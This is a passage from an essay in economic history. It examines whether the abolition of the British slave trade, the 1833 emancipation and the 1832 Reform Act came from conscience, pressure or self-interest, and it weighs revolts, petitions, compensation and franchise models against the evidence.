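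War gave Parliament another reason to act. In 1806 it banned British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies and conquered islands, which ended about three-quarters of British slaving. Supporters argued that Britain should not strengthen its rivals. Morgan takes this strategic argument seriously, while Kaufmann and Pape call it a pretence that fooled no one. When a critic accused Grenville of disguising abolition as national interest, Grenville replied that he would be glad if the charge were true, "not of the disguise, but of the abolition". Even a member who recognised the argument as a pretence could have used it as an excuse to vote yes.

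Denmark had banned the trade earlier, in a decree of March 1792 that took effect in 1803, but its ban is much weaker evidence of conscience than the date suggests. Morgan calls it a "preemptive strike". Danish officials expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then put pressure on smaller countries, and they wanted to avoid a clash at sea. They also had little to lose, since the trade hardly mattered to the Danish economy and the forts that supported it in Africa were expensive. Ernst Schimmelmann, the finance minister behind the ban, was the largest slaveholder in the Danish West Indies, but he said he rarely had to buy new Africans.

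Brown and Morgan differ on how far abolition depended on British events. Brown believes that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. Morgan thinks that British abolition can't have been a mere accident, because Denmark, the United States and Haiti all ended their slave trades at about the same time. But the Danes acted partly because they expected Britain to do the same, so their ban is not an independent case.

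### What the campaigners had to lose

Figueroa and Fouka tested whether industry produced support for abolition. They collected 12,124 antislavery petitions sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833 and matched them to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. No yearly record of local industry exists for this period, so they used two indirect measures. The first combined the share of a parish that lay over coal with the growth of coal consumption in England. The second combined the number of water mills in the parish in the fifteenth century with the growth of English industrial output.

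Figueroa and Fouka then followed each parish over time, so permanent differences between parishes could not explain the results. Petitions rose about 19% more in the parishes with the most coal than in those without coal, and about 21% more in the parishes with the most mills than in those without mills. These gaps shrank but remained after they allowed for terrain and location.

A surviving Manchester petition from 1806, with 2,348 names, offers some evidence of who was behind the petitions. Local historians traced the occupations of 281 signers and found 43 manufacturers and 42 textile workers, although Manchester had far more workers than factory owners. Manufacturers also tended to sign earlier. This suggests that they played a disproportionate part, but the occupations came from trade directories, which probably list owners more fully than their employees.

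Figueroa and Fouka explain the pattern with a simple model. Suppose that a group values abolition at *v* and would lose *s* in income from slavery. Joining the campaign costs the group *k* and raises the chance of success by *d*. The group joins when its expected gain is greater than the cost, or *d*(*v* − *s*) > *k*. Rearranging gives

*v* > *s* + *k*/*d*.

Quakers joined first because their *v* was very high, and nine of the twelve founders of the 1787 abolition society were Quakers. Manufacturers had a low *s*, and their growing wealth raised their *d* by giving them more influence. As more people joined, *k* fell for everyone else, which helped the movement spread through the middle classes.

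Individual MPs' votes on the slave trade are not available, so Figueroa and Fouka used the votes on emancipation in 1833. The table shows how many MPs in each group had links to slave ownership, and how much more or less likely they were to vote with the antislavery side at least once. The voting figures are adjusted for party, religion, education and constituency.

| Group of MPs | Share with links to slavery | Difference in likelihood of an antislavery vote |
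|---|---|---|
| Industrialists | 4% | +27 percentage points |
| Merchants | about 30% | −2 points |
| Landed gentry | about 15% | −1 point |
| Titled aristocracy | about 8% | −10 points |
| Slave owners | 100% | −21 points |

Only the results for industrialists and slave owners are statistically significant, and there were just 25 industrialists. Financial interest clearly mattered but does not explain everything, because aristocrats had fewer links to slavery than merchants did, yet were, if anything, less willing to oppose it. MPs who favoured free trade were not significantly more likely to vote against slavery, which counts against the idea that industrialists simply wanted to break up the sugar monopoly.

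Figueroa and Fouka think values account for the rest. They counted words about harm and fairness in MPs' speeches and subtracted words about loyalty and authority. Industrialists scored higher than other MPs, even outside debates on slavery, and aristocrats scored lower. But among speeches within the same debate, the industrialists' lead was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. The word list is also modern, so it is a rough guide to what people believed in 1833.

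The results support a limited version of the view that powerful groups give up harmful advantages by choice. Values seem to have led people to campaign against slavery, but mostly people who had little to lose if it ended.

### Enforcing the ban abroad

Other countries did not follow Britain's example as quickly as abolitionists had hoped. The navy could not legally search most foreign ships without a treaty, so slavers changed flags. Britain responded by expanding its patrol off West Africa, which, according to Kaufmann and Pape, grew from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s.

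Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises a study of Britain's naval patrols against the slave trade by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At the peak, more than 14% of the navy was on antislavery duty. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but they reduced the trade only modestly. In the late 1840s more than 78,000 slaves a year were still leaving West Africa, close to the record set in the 1780s.

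Force against the buyers worked better. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban that year. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80% of the Atlantic slave trade, but Brazil and Cuba stopped because Britain, a third party with a stronger navy, forced them to.

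British voters did not always put abolition first either. Import duties protected sugar from the British colonies against cheaper slave-grown sugar from elsewhere, and cost British consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. When the government tried to remove this protection in 1841, abolitionists objected, 33 of its own MPs deserted it, and the government fell. But after a popular campaign for cheaper sugar, Parliament equalised the duties in 1846. British shoppers then bought more slave-grown sugar, and sugar production and the demand for slaves rose sharply in Brazil and Cuba while the navy was still chasing slave ships.

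In 1850, Parliament rejected a proposal to withdraw the African squadron. Gwee and Tan find that ideology was the main influence on members' votes on the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on Dissenters' votes, along with habit and national prestige. Both explanations could be right, since voters with strong moral views may elect members who share them.

### Who paid for abolition

Kaufmann and Pape are right that the campaigners bore some of the losses. Dissenters paid taxes and bought sugar like everyone else, and some worked in trades that lost business. But much of the burden fell on other people. Slave merchants lost their trade, planters lost their supply of new labour, and thousands of sailors and soldiers, few of whom could vote, died enforcing the policy.

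The merchants and planters who opposed abolition gave up nothing by choice, and many of the MPs who voted for it lost little and gained some popularity. The Sheffield cutlers are a better example of voluntary sacrifice, because they asked Parliament to end a trade that they expected to profit from if it continued. Consumers are a less convincing example. They paid extra for sugar for years, but when enough of them objected, Parliament dropped the policy that kept the price high.

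The 1807 Act also did not free people who were already enslaved. Many abolitionists expected planters to treat their slaves better once they could no longer replace them from Africa, and thought that slavery would then gradually decline. It did not, and more than 800,000 people were still enslaved in the British Empire when Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833.

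## Emancipation in the British Caribbean, 1833

In 1823 British abolitionists started a new campaign, this time against slavery itself. At first they asked only for "amelioration", meaning better treatment at once and freedom at some unspecified later date. The government in London weakened the reforms, and the colonial authorities mostly ignored what was left. In 1830 the campaigners, led in Parliament by Thomas Fowell Buxton, began to demand full emancipation. Tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica then revolted, and Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833. No comparable revolt had occurred in a British colony shortly before the 1807 Act, so emancipation is a much more promising case for the pressure account.

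### The Baptist War

Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, organised the revolt in north-western Jamaica. He seems to have planned a peaceful strike, mainly to win wages. Scanlan's *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* reports that tens of thousands of enslaved workers put down their tools on Christmas Day 1831. Some planters had already heard of the plan, and the authorities had sent troops and warships. On 27 December rebels set fire to Kensington, an estate in the hills above Montego Bay, as a signal to their neighbours, and the strike turned into an armed revolt. According to The Gazette's *This month in history*, up to 60,000 people took part, a fifth of the island's slaves.

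The rebels mostly attacked property and killed about fourteen people. Ward's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (2022) reports that they damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates, and that the militia and regular army took several weeks to put the revolt down, killing around 500 slaves. The true number may be much higher. Scanlan cites a missionary's guess that militiamen murdered as many as 2,000 people, in addition to several hundred executions, but the missionary gave that figure twenty-six years later in a speech to American abolitionists.

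White colonists blamed missionaries for the revolt, wrecked Baptist and Methodist chapels, and threatened the preachers. The authorities arrested William Knibb, a Baptist missionary, and then released him. He sailed to Britain in 1832, toured the country describing what he had seen, and gave evidence to committees of both Houses of Parliament.

Historians disagree about why Jamaica's slaves revolted when they did. Some think living conditions were getting worse, because recorded deaths exceeded births by a growing margin between 1817 and 1832. Ward separated Africans from people born on the island and found that the gap came mainly from the ageing of the last Africans, whom planters could not replace after Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. Among the island-born, births roughly matched deaths by the late 1820s, and more young children were surviving. Slaves on the estates that later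 rebelled had also usually run away less often than average. Ward concludes that British politics set off the revolt. News of the abolitionists' new demand reached Jamaica, many slaves believed they had already been granted freedom, and the Baptist chapels gave them a way to organise.

### What the owners received

Parliament paid the owners for their slaves' freedom. Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, introduced the government's plan in May 1833 and called it a "mighty experiment", as the historian Dexter Gabriel notes. Under the final terms, owners shared a grant of £20 million, and the slaves received no money. The grant equalled 5% of Britain's national income, according to Leon-Ablan's *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (2024). It was about three-fifths of the sum that the Anti-Slavery Society itself had estimated in 1825.

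The freed people also had to keep working for their former owners, without wages, for up to 45 hours a week. The government called this "apprenticeship" and said it would teach people to be free, but in effect it made them pay for part of their own freedom. Stanley first proposed a twelve-year term. On 24 July 1833 the government won a vote on the scheme by only 158 to 151, and the next day it agreed to a much shorter one. The Act bound field workers until 1840 and everyone else until 1838.

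More than 25,000 people owned slaves in the colonies. Besides large planters, they included widows with two or three slaves to rent out, and London bankers who had taken over estates when borrowers defaulted. By the 1820s slaves had become hard to sell, because few people in Britain wanted Caribbean property and the law largely prevented owners from moving slaves to colonies where prices were higher. Compensation turned this property into cash, and Leon-Ablan calls it "a bailout in all but name".

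Compensation appealed to some slave owners. Leon-Ablan gives the example of the Marquess of Chandos, who led the West India lobby. Early in 1833 he announced that he now supported abolition, and he claimed compensation for 379 slaves in Jamaica. Because he stood to gain money, his change of position is weak evidence that he acted from conscience. The government also had practical reasons to pay, since it needed colonial officials to carry out the law and did not want Jamaica to declare independence. Most of the MPs who approved the grant were spending taxpayers' money rather than their own.

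The Act freed more people than any other emancipation in the Atlantic world before the American Civil War, according to *New Histories of Atlantic Slavery and Emancipation* (2026), an American Historical Association panel abstract.

### Did revolts come before emancipation?

The Baptist War ended about eighteen months before the Commons approved the bill, which fits Nelly Schmidt's claim that a revolt came before every colonial emancipation and hastened it. The claim fits the Danish West Indies very well. In July 1848 thousands of slaves on St Croix marched on the town of Frederiksted, and the governor declared them free that day, although Denmark had planned to wait until 1859. Schmidt's claim fits the Dutch colonies poorly, because the largest revolt on Curaçao took place in 1795 and the Dutch did not free their slaves until 1863.

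In the French colonies, the order of events in 1848 was the reverse of what Schmidt describes. *Slave uprisings in french colonies*, an essay published by the French national library (BnF), explains that slaves on Martinique revolted after hearing that the new government in Paris was about to free them. Fifty-eight people died in the revolt, which brought emancipation forward by several months. On both Martinique and St Croix, slaves hastened a reform that was already coming.

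Marques objects that Schmidt also leaves out most Western countries. Several northern American states, for example, acted against slavery without a revolt. History Today's *Anti-Slavery and the French Revolution* lists Vermont, which banned slavery in 1777, and Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and Connecticut, which passed laws by 1784 to free slaves' children once they grew up. But these states had few slaves, and their laws left plantation slavery untouched. They show that legislators could act without a revolt when slaveholders had little to lose, much less than Jamaica's planters did.

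Marques thinks historians have usually confused cause and effect where a revolt and an emancipation came close together. Ward's findings partly support him, since the British campaign helped start the Baptist War. But the revolt could still have changed British politics, even though the campaign helped cause it.

Other historians give the rebels more credit without making them the main cause. Seymour Drescher, whose *Econocide* challenged the economic explanation of the 1807 Act, argues that the later British slave revolts came to resemble popular protest in Britain. The rebels killed few whites, which made them easier for abolitionists to defend. Even so, Drescher thinks political campaigning did more than slave armies to end slavery in most countries.

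Robin Blackburn, who replied to Marques in *The Role of Slave Resistance in Slave Emancipation* (2010), has long argued that several causes worked together to end slavery. According to The Nation (2024), he finds in his more recent history of slavery's last strongholds in the Americas that ending it took grassroots activism, state intervention and war. If Blackburn is right, each might have failed without the others.

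### Saint-Domingue, where slaves won by force

Only in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, did slaves free themselves by force. The Bibliothèque nationale de France counts about fifteen revolts in the Americas with at least 1,000 enslaved participants, nearly half of them in Saint-Domingue between 1791 and 1793. Most lasted only days, weeks or months. The uprising that began on the colony's northern plain in August 1791 lasted two years, until France's representatives abolished slavery there.

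In early negotiations, the rebels' leaders demanded freedom only for themselves and their families rather than abolition. This angered their followers, and the colonists refused even that. The rebels were badly armed and soon had to retreat from the plain to the mountains, but nobody could defeat them there. The whites were also fighting a civil war against the colony's free people of colour, and tropical fevers quickly ravaged the 12,000 troops that France sent in 1792.

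In 1793 the whites and free people of colour joined forces, and the rebels looked likely to lose. Then France went to war with Britain and Spain. French reinforcements could no longer cross the Atlantic safely, and Spain invaded the colony and recruited the rebels as soldiers. The French commissioners governing Saint-Domingue declared slavery abolished in a desperate attempt to keep the colony. BnF's essay attributes the decision to the military crisis, the undefeated revolt and the abolitionist past of one of the commissioners. The rebels' success depended partly on disease and on foreign governments that had no interest in ending slavery.

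France extended abolition to its other colonies in 1794, but Napoleon reversed it in 1802. His troops re-enslaved the people of Guadeloupe, who were not freed again until 1848. In Saint-Domingue an army of former slaves defeated the French, and Haiti declared independence in 1804. Abolition lasted only where the people it freed could defend it, which is a clear example of the commitment problem. According to descriptions of *Haitian Revolutionary Studies* (Geggus 2002), the Haitian Revolution freed 500,000 people and humiliated three colonial powers. Geggus also gives weight to the manoeuvres of the colonial powers and their opponents.

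Jamaica's rebels were less fortunate. Britain was at peace, no foreign power helped them, and the army defeated them within weeks. If their revolt helped to end slavery, it must have been by changing what people in Britain wanted.

### A test using votes in Parliament

Gabriel Leon-Ablan, a political economist at King's College London, thinks the revolts changed what slave owners wanted. In this account, revolts destroyed property, disrupted exports and made the colonies more expensive to defend, which lowered the value of slaves. Owners living in Britain became more eager to exchange their slaves for compensation and pressed their local MPs to support abolition.

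Leon-Ablan tested this on 192 borough constituencies in England and Wales. Compensation records show where owners lived and in which colonies they held slaves. A constituency was more exposed to revolts if more of its residents owned slaves in colonies that had a revolt of at least 1,000 people between 1823 and 1832. Leon-Ablan then checked whether any of a constituency's MPs sided with the abolitionists in at least one of seven votes in June and July 1833.

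Constituencies with more affected slave owners were more likely to have an MP who voted for abolition. The estimated coefficient is about 0.14, so doubling the number of affected owners is associated with a rise of roughly nine percentage points in the chance of an abolitionist vote. The estimate controls for differences between counties, petitioning, sugar exports, the total number of local slave owners, whether a local MP owned slaves, and whether the Reform Act of 1832 had created the seat.

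Leon-Ablan calculates that without the revolts, the abolitionists would have lost the votes of 37 to 43 constituencies. That would be a surprisingly large share, over two-fifths of the 89 that supported them at least once. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 80 votes.

The best support comes from a comparison within Jamaica. The Baptist War affected only four parishes in the north-west. Constituencies where more residents owned slaves in those parishes were more likely to back the abolitionists, even compared with constituencies whose residents owned slaves elsewhere on the island. The result is therefore less likely to reflect only some difference between Jamaica and other colonies.

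Comparisons between colonies are less convincing. Leon-Ablan finds a statistically significant effect for owners in Jamaica and Guiana, which had large revolts, but not for owners in Barbados, Antigua or St Vincent, and concludes that only revolts mattered. But the estimate for St Vincent is slightly larger than the one for Jamaica and falls short of significance because it is less precise, so it is weak evidence of no effect. Antigua is also a doubtful example of a colony without a revolt, because the study's appendix lists one there in 1831 involving thousands of slaves.

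Town size could explain part of the pattern. Bigger towns probably had more slave owners and also more of the Dissenters and manufacturers who opposed slavery, and the study does not control for population. Leon-Ablan's evidence against this kind of explanation comes from the election held around the end of 1832, when abolitionists asked candidates to pledge their support. Exposed constituencies were no more likely to have a pledged candidate or to elect one. This suggests they were not especially hostile to slavery beforehand, although the comparison of winners covers only 81 constituencies and could easily miss a real difference.

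The pledges also strongly predicted how MPs voted. About 60% of MPs who had made one sided with the abolitionists at least once, compared with 26% of those who had not. After allowing for exposure to revolts, constituencies that elected a pledged candidate were about 42 percentage points more likely to have an MP who sided with the abolitionists at least once. Some of these MPs were presumably convinced already, and others may have feared their voters, but neither group needed direction from slave owners.

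### The problem with the seven votes

The main difficulty is that Leon-Ablan uses MPs' votes on the bill's terms rather than on the bill itself. The bill passed its second reading unopposed, so that stage does not show which MPs supported or opposed it. In all seven votes on the terms, the abolitionists wanted terms that were worse for owners.

On 10 June, 42 MPs voted to give apprentices wages and 324 voted against. The next day 56 voted to cut the compensation from £20 million to £15 million, and 77 voted against paying the £20 million at all. In July the abolitionists opposed apprenticeship in two votes. On 31 July they opposed writing the full £20 million into the bill, then tried to hold back half of it until apprenticeship had ended.

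An owner who wanted to be paid for giving up slaves should have wanted the local MP to vote against the abolitionists every time, so the results don't fit the explanation well. Figueroa and Fouka found that MPs who owned slaves were much less likely than others to cast an antislavery vote in 1833, which makes it even harder to believe that owners were behind these votes.

The explanation might still hold in a narrower form. An MP counts as an abolitionist if he voted with the abolitionists even once, and the closest vote, on 24 July, was about apprenticeship. Some owners who lived in Britain and wanted cash may have cared little about keeping their workers for a few more years. If so, exposure should predict votes against apprenticeship but not votes to reduce or delay compensation. Analysing the seven votes separately would test this, but Leon-Ablan combines them.

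Leon-Ablan finds that exposed constituencies sent more petitions for abolition after a revolt, and argues that slave owners were probably responsible, since ordinary campaigners would not have known who owned slaves in which colony. But petitioning was the abolitionists' main method, so it seems at least as likely that news of a revolt prompted campaigners in towns with close ties to the Caribbean to petition.

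### Prices, fear and outrage

A revolt could have led to reform in at least three ways. It could have lowered the value of slaves and made owners more willing to sell. It could have made ministers fear another revolt. And the violence used to suppress it could have shocked people in Britain into demanding change.

The evidence that slaves lost value is incomplete. Leon-Ablan collected Jamaican slave prices from the sales of bankrupt estates and found a sudden drop after a revolt in the winter of 1823–24. But the series stops in 1827, four years before the Baptist War. The drop also came shortly after abolitionists restarted their campaign and slaves revolted in Demerara, part of Guiana, so the prices alone don't show which event caused it. The Baptist War sharply raised Jamaica's security spending and hurt its exports, but owners do not seem to have given up on slavery before the war. Ward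 reads the improving survival of slave children, who would not be useful workers for years, as a sign that owners were still planning for the long term.

Fear of another revolt is a more convincing motive for the government. Ward states that Parliament acted to prevent renewed disorder, and abolitionists had warned owners that they could lose everything in the next uprising. In 1833 Britain also took over the cost of Jamaica's security, so another revolt would have cost British taxpayers more. But fear alone cannot explain emancipation. Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* counts about 70 planned revolts in British colonies between 1649 and 1833, and for most of that time the authorities responded with militias and executions. The government could have sent more soldiers in 1832 too, but emancipation had become a realistic alternative because a large movement in Britain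 was demanding it.

Of these routes, outrage depended most on the antislavery movement. Scanlan writes that the attacks on white missionaries "forced Parliament's hand" because they showed that the planters could not be trusted. The missionaries belonged to the same churches as many of the movement's keenest supporters, some of whom could now vote. It is uncomfortable that violence against a few white preachers seems to have moved the British public so much when the colonists had just killed hundreds of Black rebels.

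The 1823 revolt in Demerara shows how much the state of British politics mattered. The revolt was large, and a court-martial condemned John Smith, a white missionary, to death for his supposed part in it. He died in prison. The Commons debated his treatment in June 1824 and rejected a motion condemning the trial. Neither the revolt nor Smith's death led Parliament to free anyone. At that time even the abolitionists were asking only for better conditions for enslaved people.

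Enslaved people also gave the campaign evidence without taking up arms. *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, an article in the American Historical Review, describes how they used early nineteenth-century reforms to bring complaints of abuse before colonial magistrates. By the 1820s groups of slaves were doing this across the empire. The case files reached London, where officials cited them when criticizing slave law and abolitionists used them to argue for immediate freedom. These complaints put pressure on owners, but they could influence Parliament only if people there cared about what they read.

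Apprenticeship ended in a similar mix of circumstances. Abolitionists visited the colonies, published accounts of floggings and forced labour, and organised another wave of petitions. In 1838 the colonial assemblies freed the field workers two years early. Planters were under pressure from London and worried that field workers would refuse to keep working once the other apprentices were free, though there had been no second Baptist War.

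## The British Reform Act of 1832

The Parliament that voted to end slavery in 1833 was the first elected under the Reform Act of 1832, which had given more men the vote and moved seats from half-empty villages to industrial towns. The politicians who passed the Act owed their positions to the old system, and every new voter made the existing ones less powerful. Economists have studied it closely because it is a well-recorded case of an elite sharing power without a revolution. Most of them explain it by fear or self-interest and give little weight to conscience.

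### Who could vote

The rules in England's 244 constituencies had hardly changed in the two centuries before the Act. At most 3% of the English population could vote, according to Aidt and Franck (2015) in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*. Most of the old port of Dunwich had fallen into the sea, but its remaining 33 or so voters still chose two members of Parliament, while Manchester had none of its own. In many small boroughs, a rich landowner effectively picked the MPs. Men voted in public, which made it easy to bribe or bully them.

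The Act extended the vote to men in the towns who occupied property worth at least £10 a year, and to better-off tenants in the counties. England's electorate grew from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%. For the United Kingdom, *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) puts the electorate at 11.8% of adult men before the Act and 17.4% after. More than four-fifths of men and all women still could not vote.

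Reform nearly failed several times. The Whig leader Charles Grey became prime minister in November 1830 after a long period of mostly Tory rule. On 22 March 1831 the Commons backed his first reform bill by 302 votes to 301. The government then lost a vote on a detail, and Grey asked for an election. It became almost a referendum on reform, and the reformers won comfortably. The House of Lords rejected a second bill that October, and riots followed. When the Lords obstructed a third bill in May 1832, Grey resigned, the Tory Duke of Wellington failed to form a government, and unrest spread through the industrial Midlands and North. King William IV finally agreed to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and the existing lords gave way in June.

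### Why a promise was not enough

The best-known explanation is that the elite feared a revolution. But that fear alone doesn't explain why they gave up power instead of handing out money to calm people down. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the elite could not commit to continued payments, since they could stop paying as soon as the danger was over. King John's barons faced the same commitment problem after Magna Carta.

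Their model has a rich elite that holds all the power and a poor majority without votes. The poor can always revolt successfully, but a revolt destroys part of the economy. In most periods it would destroy too much to be worth attempting. Occasionally, perhaps because of a slump or a war, revolt becomes attractive. The chance of this is the same in every period, whatever happened in the last one.

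At the start of each period in the model, everyone learns whether a revolt would be worthwhile. The elite then either extend the vote permanently or keep power. If they keep power, they also set a tax, and everyone gets an equal share of the proceeds, which benefits the poor at the expense of the rich. The poor then decide whether to revolt.

The elite set the tax at zero in quiet periods, since nobody can make them pay. In dangerous periods they would prefer to tax themselves for a while, because they lose less that way than by giving up power. But the poor know that the money will stop when the danger passes. If dangerous periods are rare, even the highest tax the elite can offer is not enough. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they are the majority and can then set the tax in quiet periods too.

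### A worked example

Suppose a revolt now would be worth 60 to the people without votes, after allowing for the damage. The elite can transfer at most 10 to them in each period. People care somewhat less about the future, so 10 next period is worth 9 today, 10 the period after is worth 8.1, and so on. A transfer of 10 in every period, starting now, is therefore worth 100. Extending the vote would secure this amount, because the new majority would choose the transfer every time.

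Without the vote, people get 10 today and another 10 only in periods when the threat returns. If it returns with probability *q* in any given period, the elite's offer is worth

10 + 90*q*.

If the threat will never return (*q* = 0), the offer is worth only today's 10. At *q* = 0.2 it is worth 28, still far less than a revolt, so transfers alone will fail. At *q* = 0.8 it is worth 82, and the elite can stay in power without extending the vote. They wouldn't have to pay the full 10, since about 7.3 each time would make the offer worth 60.

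This implies, oddly, that people who can frequently threaten the elite are less likely to get the vote. They can believe the elite's promise to keep paying them, because the elite will have to do so anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote. But Germany is an awkward example because, by their own account, all German men over 25 could vote after 1870, although landlords controlled voting in the countryside and the parliament could not appoint ministers.

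The original paper's main proposition was also too simple. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) revises it, and *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (Acemoglu, 2026), a set of lectures, gives the current result. The model still has one range in which the elite extend the vote and another in which they pay, but between the two there is now a range in which they extend the vote only some of the time and a revolt can happen.

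The example shows why. At *q* = 0.2, the offer is worth 28 only if people expect never to get the vote. If they instead expect to get it the next time a threat arises, that expectation is worth about 64 today, even allowing for the wait, which is more than a revolt is worth. The elite could then refuse the vote this time without provoking a revolt. But they would have the same reason to refuse next time, so people could not count on getting the vote. Neither always conceding nor never conceding is stable, so the elite take a chance, sometimes extending the vote and sometimes refusing it. With these numbers, they are certain to extend it only if *q* is below about 0.11.

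The correction makes the theory less reassuring, because a revolt can break out even when both sides understand the situation perfectly. The corrected version may also fit 1832 better than the original. The Lords rejected reform in October 1831, riots followed, and the Lords gave way only after obstructing it again.

Acemoglu also considers what happens if the elite can use repression. They use it when they would lose little enough by doing so, and they accept larger losses from it in very unequal societies, where they would lose more under democracy. In that version, democracy emerges only at middling levels of inequality. Repression was an option in Britain, since Grey's own government put down the rural riots of 1830–31 by force, with tacit Tory support.

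### The rioters got nothing

The model fits poorly with who gained the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson note in a footnote that extending the vote to only some of the poor would not help the elite. The poor still can't set the tax unless they become a majority of voters, so the reform would not be a binding commitment. But Parliament passed this kind of reform in 1832. Farm labourers and most urban workers gained no votes, and they had little reason to expect the new voters to look after them.

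Redistribution did not follow quickly either. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) reports that spending on poor relief peaked at 2% of national income in 1820 and was below 1% for most of the rest of the century. In the figures Acemoglu and Robinson use, income inequality in England and Wales was much higher in 1871 than in 1823. They date the turn towards redistribution to the Reform Acts of 1867 and 1884, which gave many working men the vote.

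They suggest adding a middle class to the model to account for gradual reform. The elite could then remove the danger by satisfying only the most powerful of those without votes. Some radicals at the time thought this was happening. In November 1831 a writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a working-class newspaper, compared the government to a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each, pays the five strongest and most influential in full, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. The five represented the middle class, who the writer complained had deserted the workers who campaigned alongside them.

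If that is right, the Act supports the view that powerful groups yield to pressure, but it is discouraging for weak groups. The people who could cause the most trouble got the vote, while the allies whose support had made their threat credible did not.

Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote back, though their own account of France shows that this can happen. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. British voters kept the vote they won in 1832, but the elite's promise was believable only because it would have been hard to undo.

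### What Grey meant by "revolution"

Acemoglu and Robinson quote Grey as telling Parliament, when he introduced the bill in 1831, that he wanted reform to prevent revolution. Aidt and Jensen (2011) use the same famous quotation in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, which tests the theory across Europe. But in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, Osborne (2024) checked the parliamentary record and found that the quotation joins two statements from different occasions. Grey made the one about revolution in November 1830, in his first speech as prime minister, before there was a bill. His exact words were "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution."

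Osborne also thinks that by "revolution" Grey meant a sweeping change to the electoral system, such as a vote for every man, and not an uprising. The context gives this reading some support, since Grey had just said that people who would reject a moderate reform "expect revolution and not reform". But earlier in the speech he had said that public confidence in Parliament was essential to the country's safety, so he may have had both dangers in mind. On either reading, he wanted to concede a little to avoid having to concede much more.

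The speech is weak evidence of his motives, because he was addressing lords who disliked reform and he had reason to frighten them. Investors, who had money at stake, had less reason to exaggerate. Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt found that the interest rate on British government bonds rose before the Act and fell immediately after it passed. This suggests that investors thought the situation was dangerous, although they may have worried about political deadlock as much as revolution. Historians still disagree about whether a revolution was likely. Joseph Hamburger called the threat a bluff by the Radicals, but a bluff could still have worked if enough politicians believed it.

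### Riots and the election of 1831

From August 1830 to the spring of 1831, farm labourers across much of England broke threshing machines, burned haystacks and demanded higher wages in what became known as the Swing riots. The worst of the violence came between two general elections, so Aidt and Franck could test whether seeing it changed how people voted.

They mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared each count with the share of the constituency's seats won in 1831 by Whigs and Radicals, who supported reform. They took account of the share those parties had won in 1830, so that places that had always voted Whig would not distort the result.

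Places with many riots might still have differed in other ways that made voters turn to reform in 1831. Aidt and Franck therefore used an instrument, meaning something that affected the number of riots and should have affected the vote only through them. Their instrument was the travel time from Sevenoaks, a village in Kent, to each constituency on the roads of 1830. The first three riots broke out in Sevenoaks on 3 August 1830, and later ones spread along the roads as labourers saw others rioting.

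By the simplest estimate, the riots explain about half the rise in the reformers' average share of seats between the two elections. Aidt and Franck got effects two to five times as large when they used the instrument or compared otherwise similar constituencies. The largest is about two and a half times the actual rise, which implies that the reformers' share would have fallen without the riots. That is possible, but the simplest estimate is easier to believe.

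Two checks support these estimates. The riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. Hidden differences between constituencies would have to matter two and a half times as much as the measured ones to account for the simplest estimate. The instrument is more questionable, because Sevenoaks is close to London. Constituencies that the riots reached sooner may also have got London news sooner, and that news could have influenced the vote independently of the riots.

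Even if the riots caused the swing, they may not have done so through fear. A shopkeeper who saw a burning barn may have feared a revolution, or may have decided that Parliament needed changing because it had let things get so bad. It is also unclear why frightened voters would expect the bill to calm labourers who would still be unable to vote. Perhaps they worried that the next riot would have middle-class leaders.

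### What moved the MPs

In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), the same economists, Aidt and Franck, studied the Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the reformers won by one vote. They tested whether fear, public opinion and self-interest influenced MPs. They measured fear by the amount of violent unrest around each MP's constituency, and public opinion by petitions, meetings and peaceful demonstrations. They measured self-interest by what each MP stood to gain or lose, since the draft bill listed the places that would lose seats and those that would receive them.

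Among MPs of the same party, those whose constituencies lay in counties that would gain seats were more likely to support the bill. Violence in towns also influenced MPs' votes, but rural riots did not. When Aidt and Franck compared the explanations directly, they found that petitions and peaceful campaigning mattered more than fear of urban violence.

They also calculate that the bill would have failed without the influence of urban violence, campaigning or self-interest. But the vote was won by 302 to 301, so anything that changed a couple of minds was decisive, and we can learn little from the calculation about how important each influence was.

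Strangely, the Swing riots seem to have influenced voters in the 1831 election but not MPs a few weeks earlier. One possible reason is that most MPs did not live in the places they represented, and most had a home in London. They could read about a riot in their constituency without seeing one, while the voters lived among the rioters.

The importance of petitions is some evidence against the strict view that powerful groups yield only when resisting would hurt them, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. An MP can learn from a petition what people want, or become convinced that they are right. A huge peaceful meeting also shows him how many people might turn up to a violent one. Aidt and Franck can separate peaceful protest from violence, but they can't tell whether an MP who responded to peaceful protest was convinced or alarmed.

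### Did part of the elite gain from reform?

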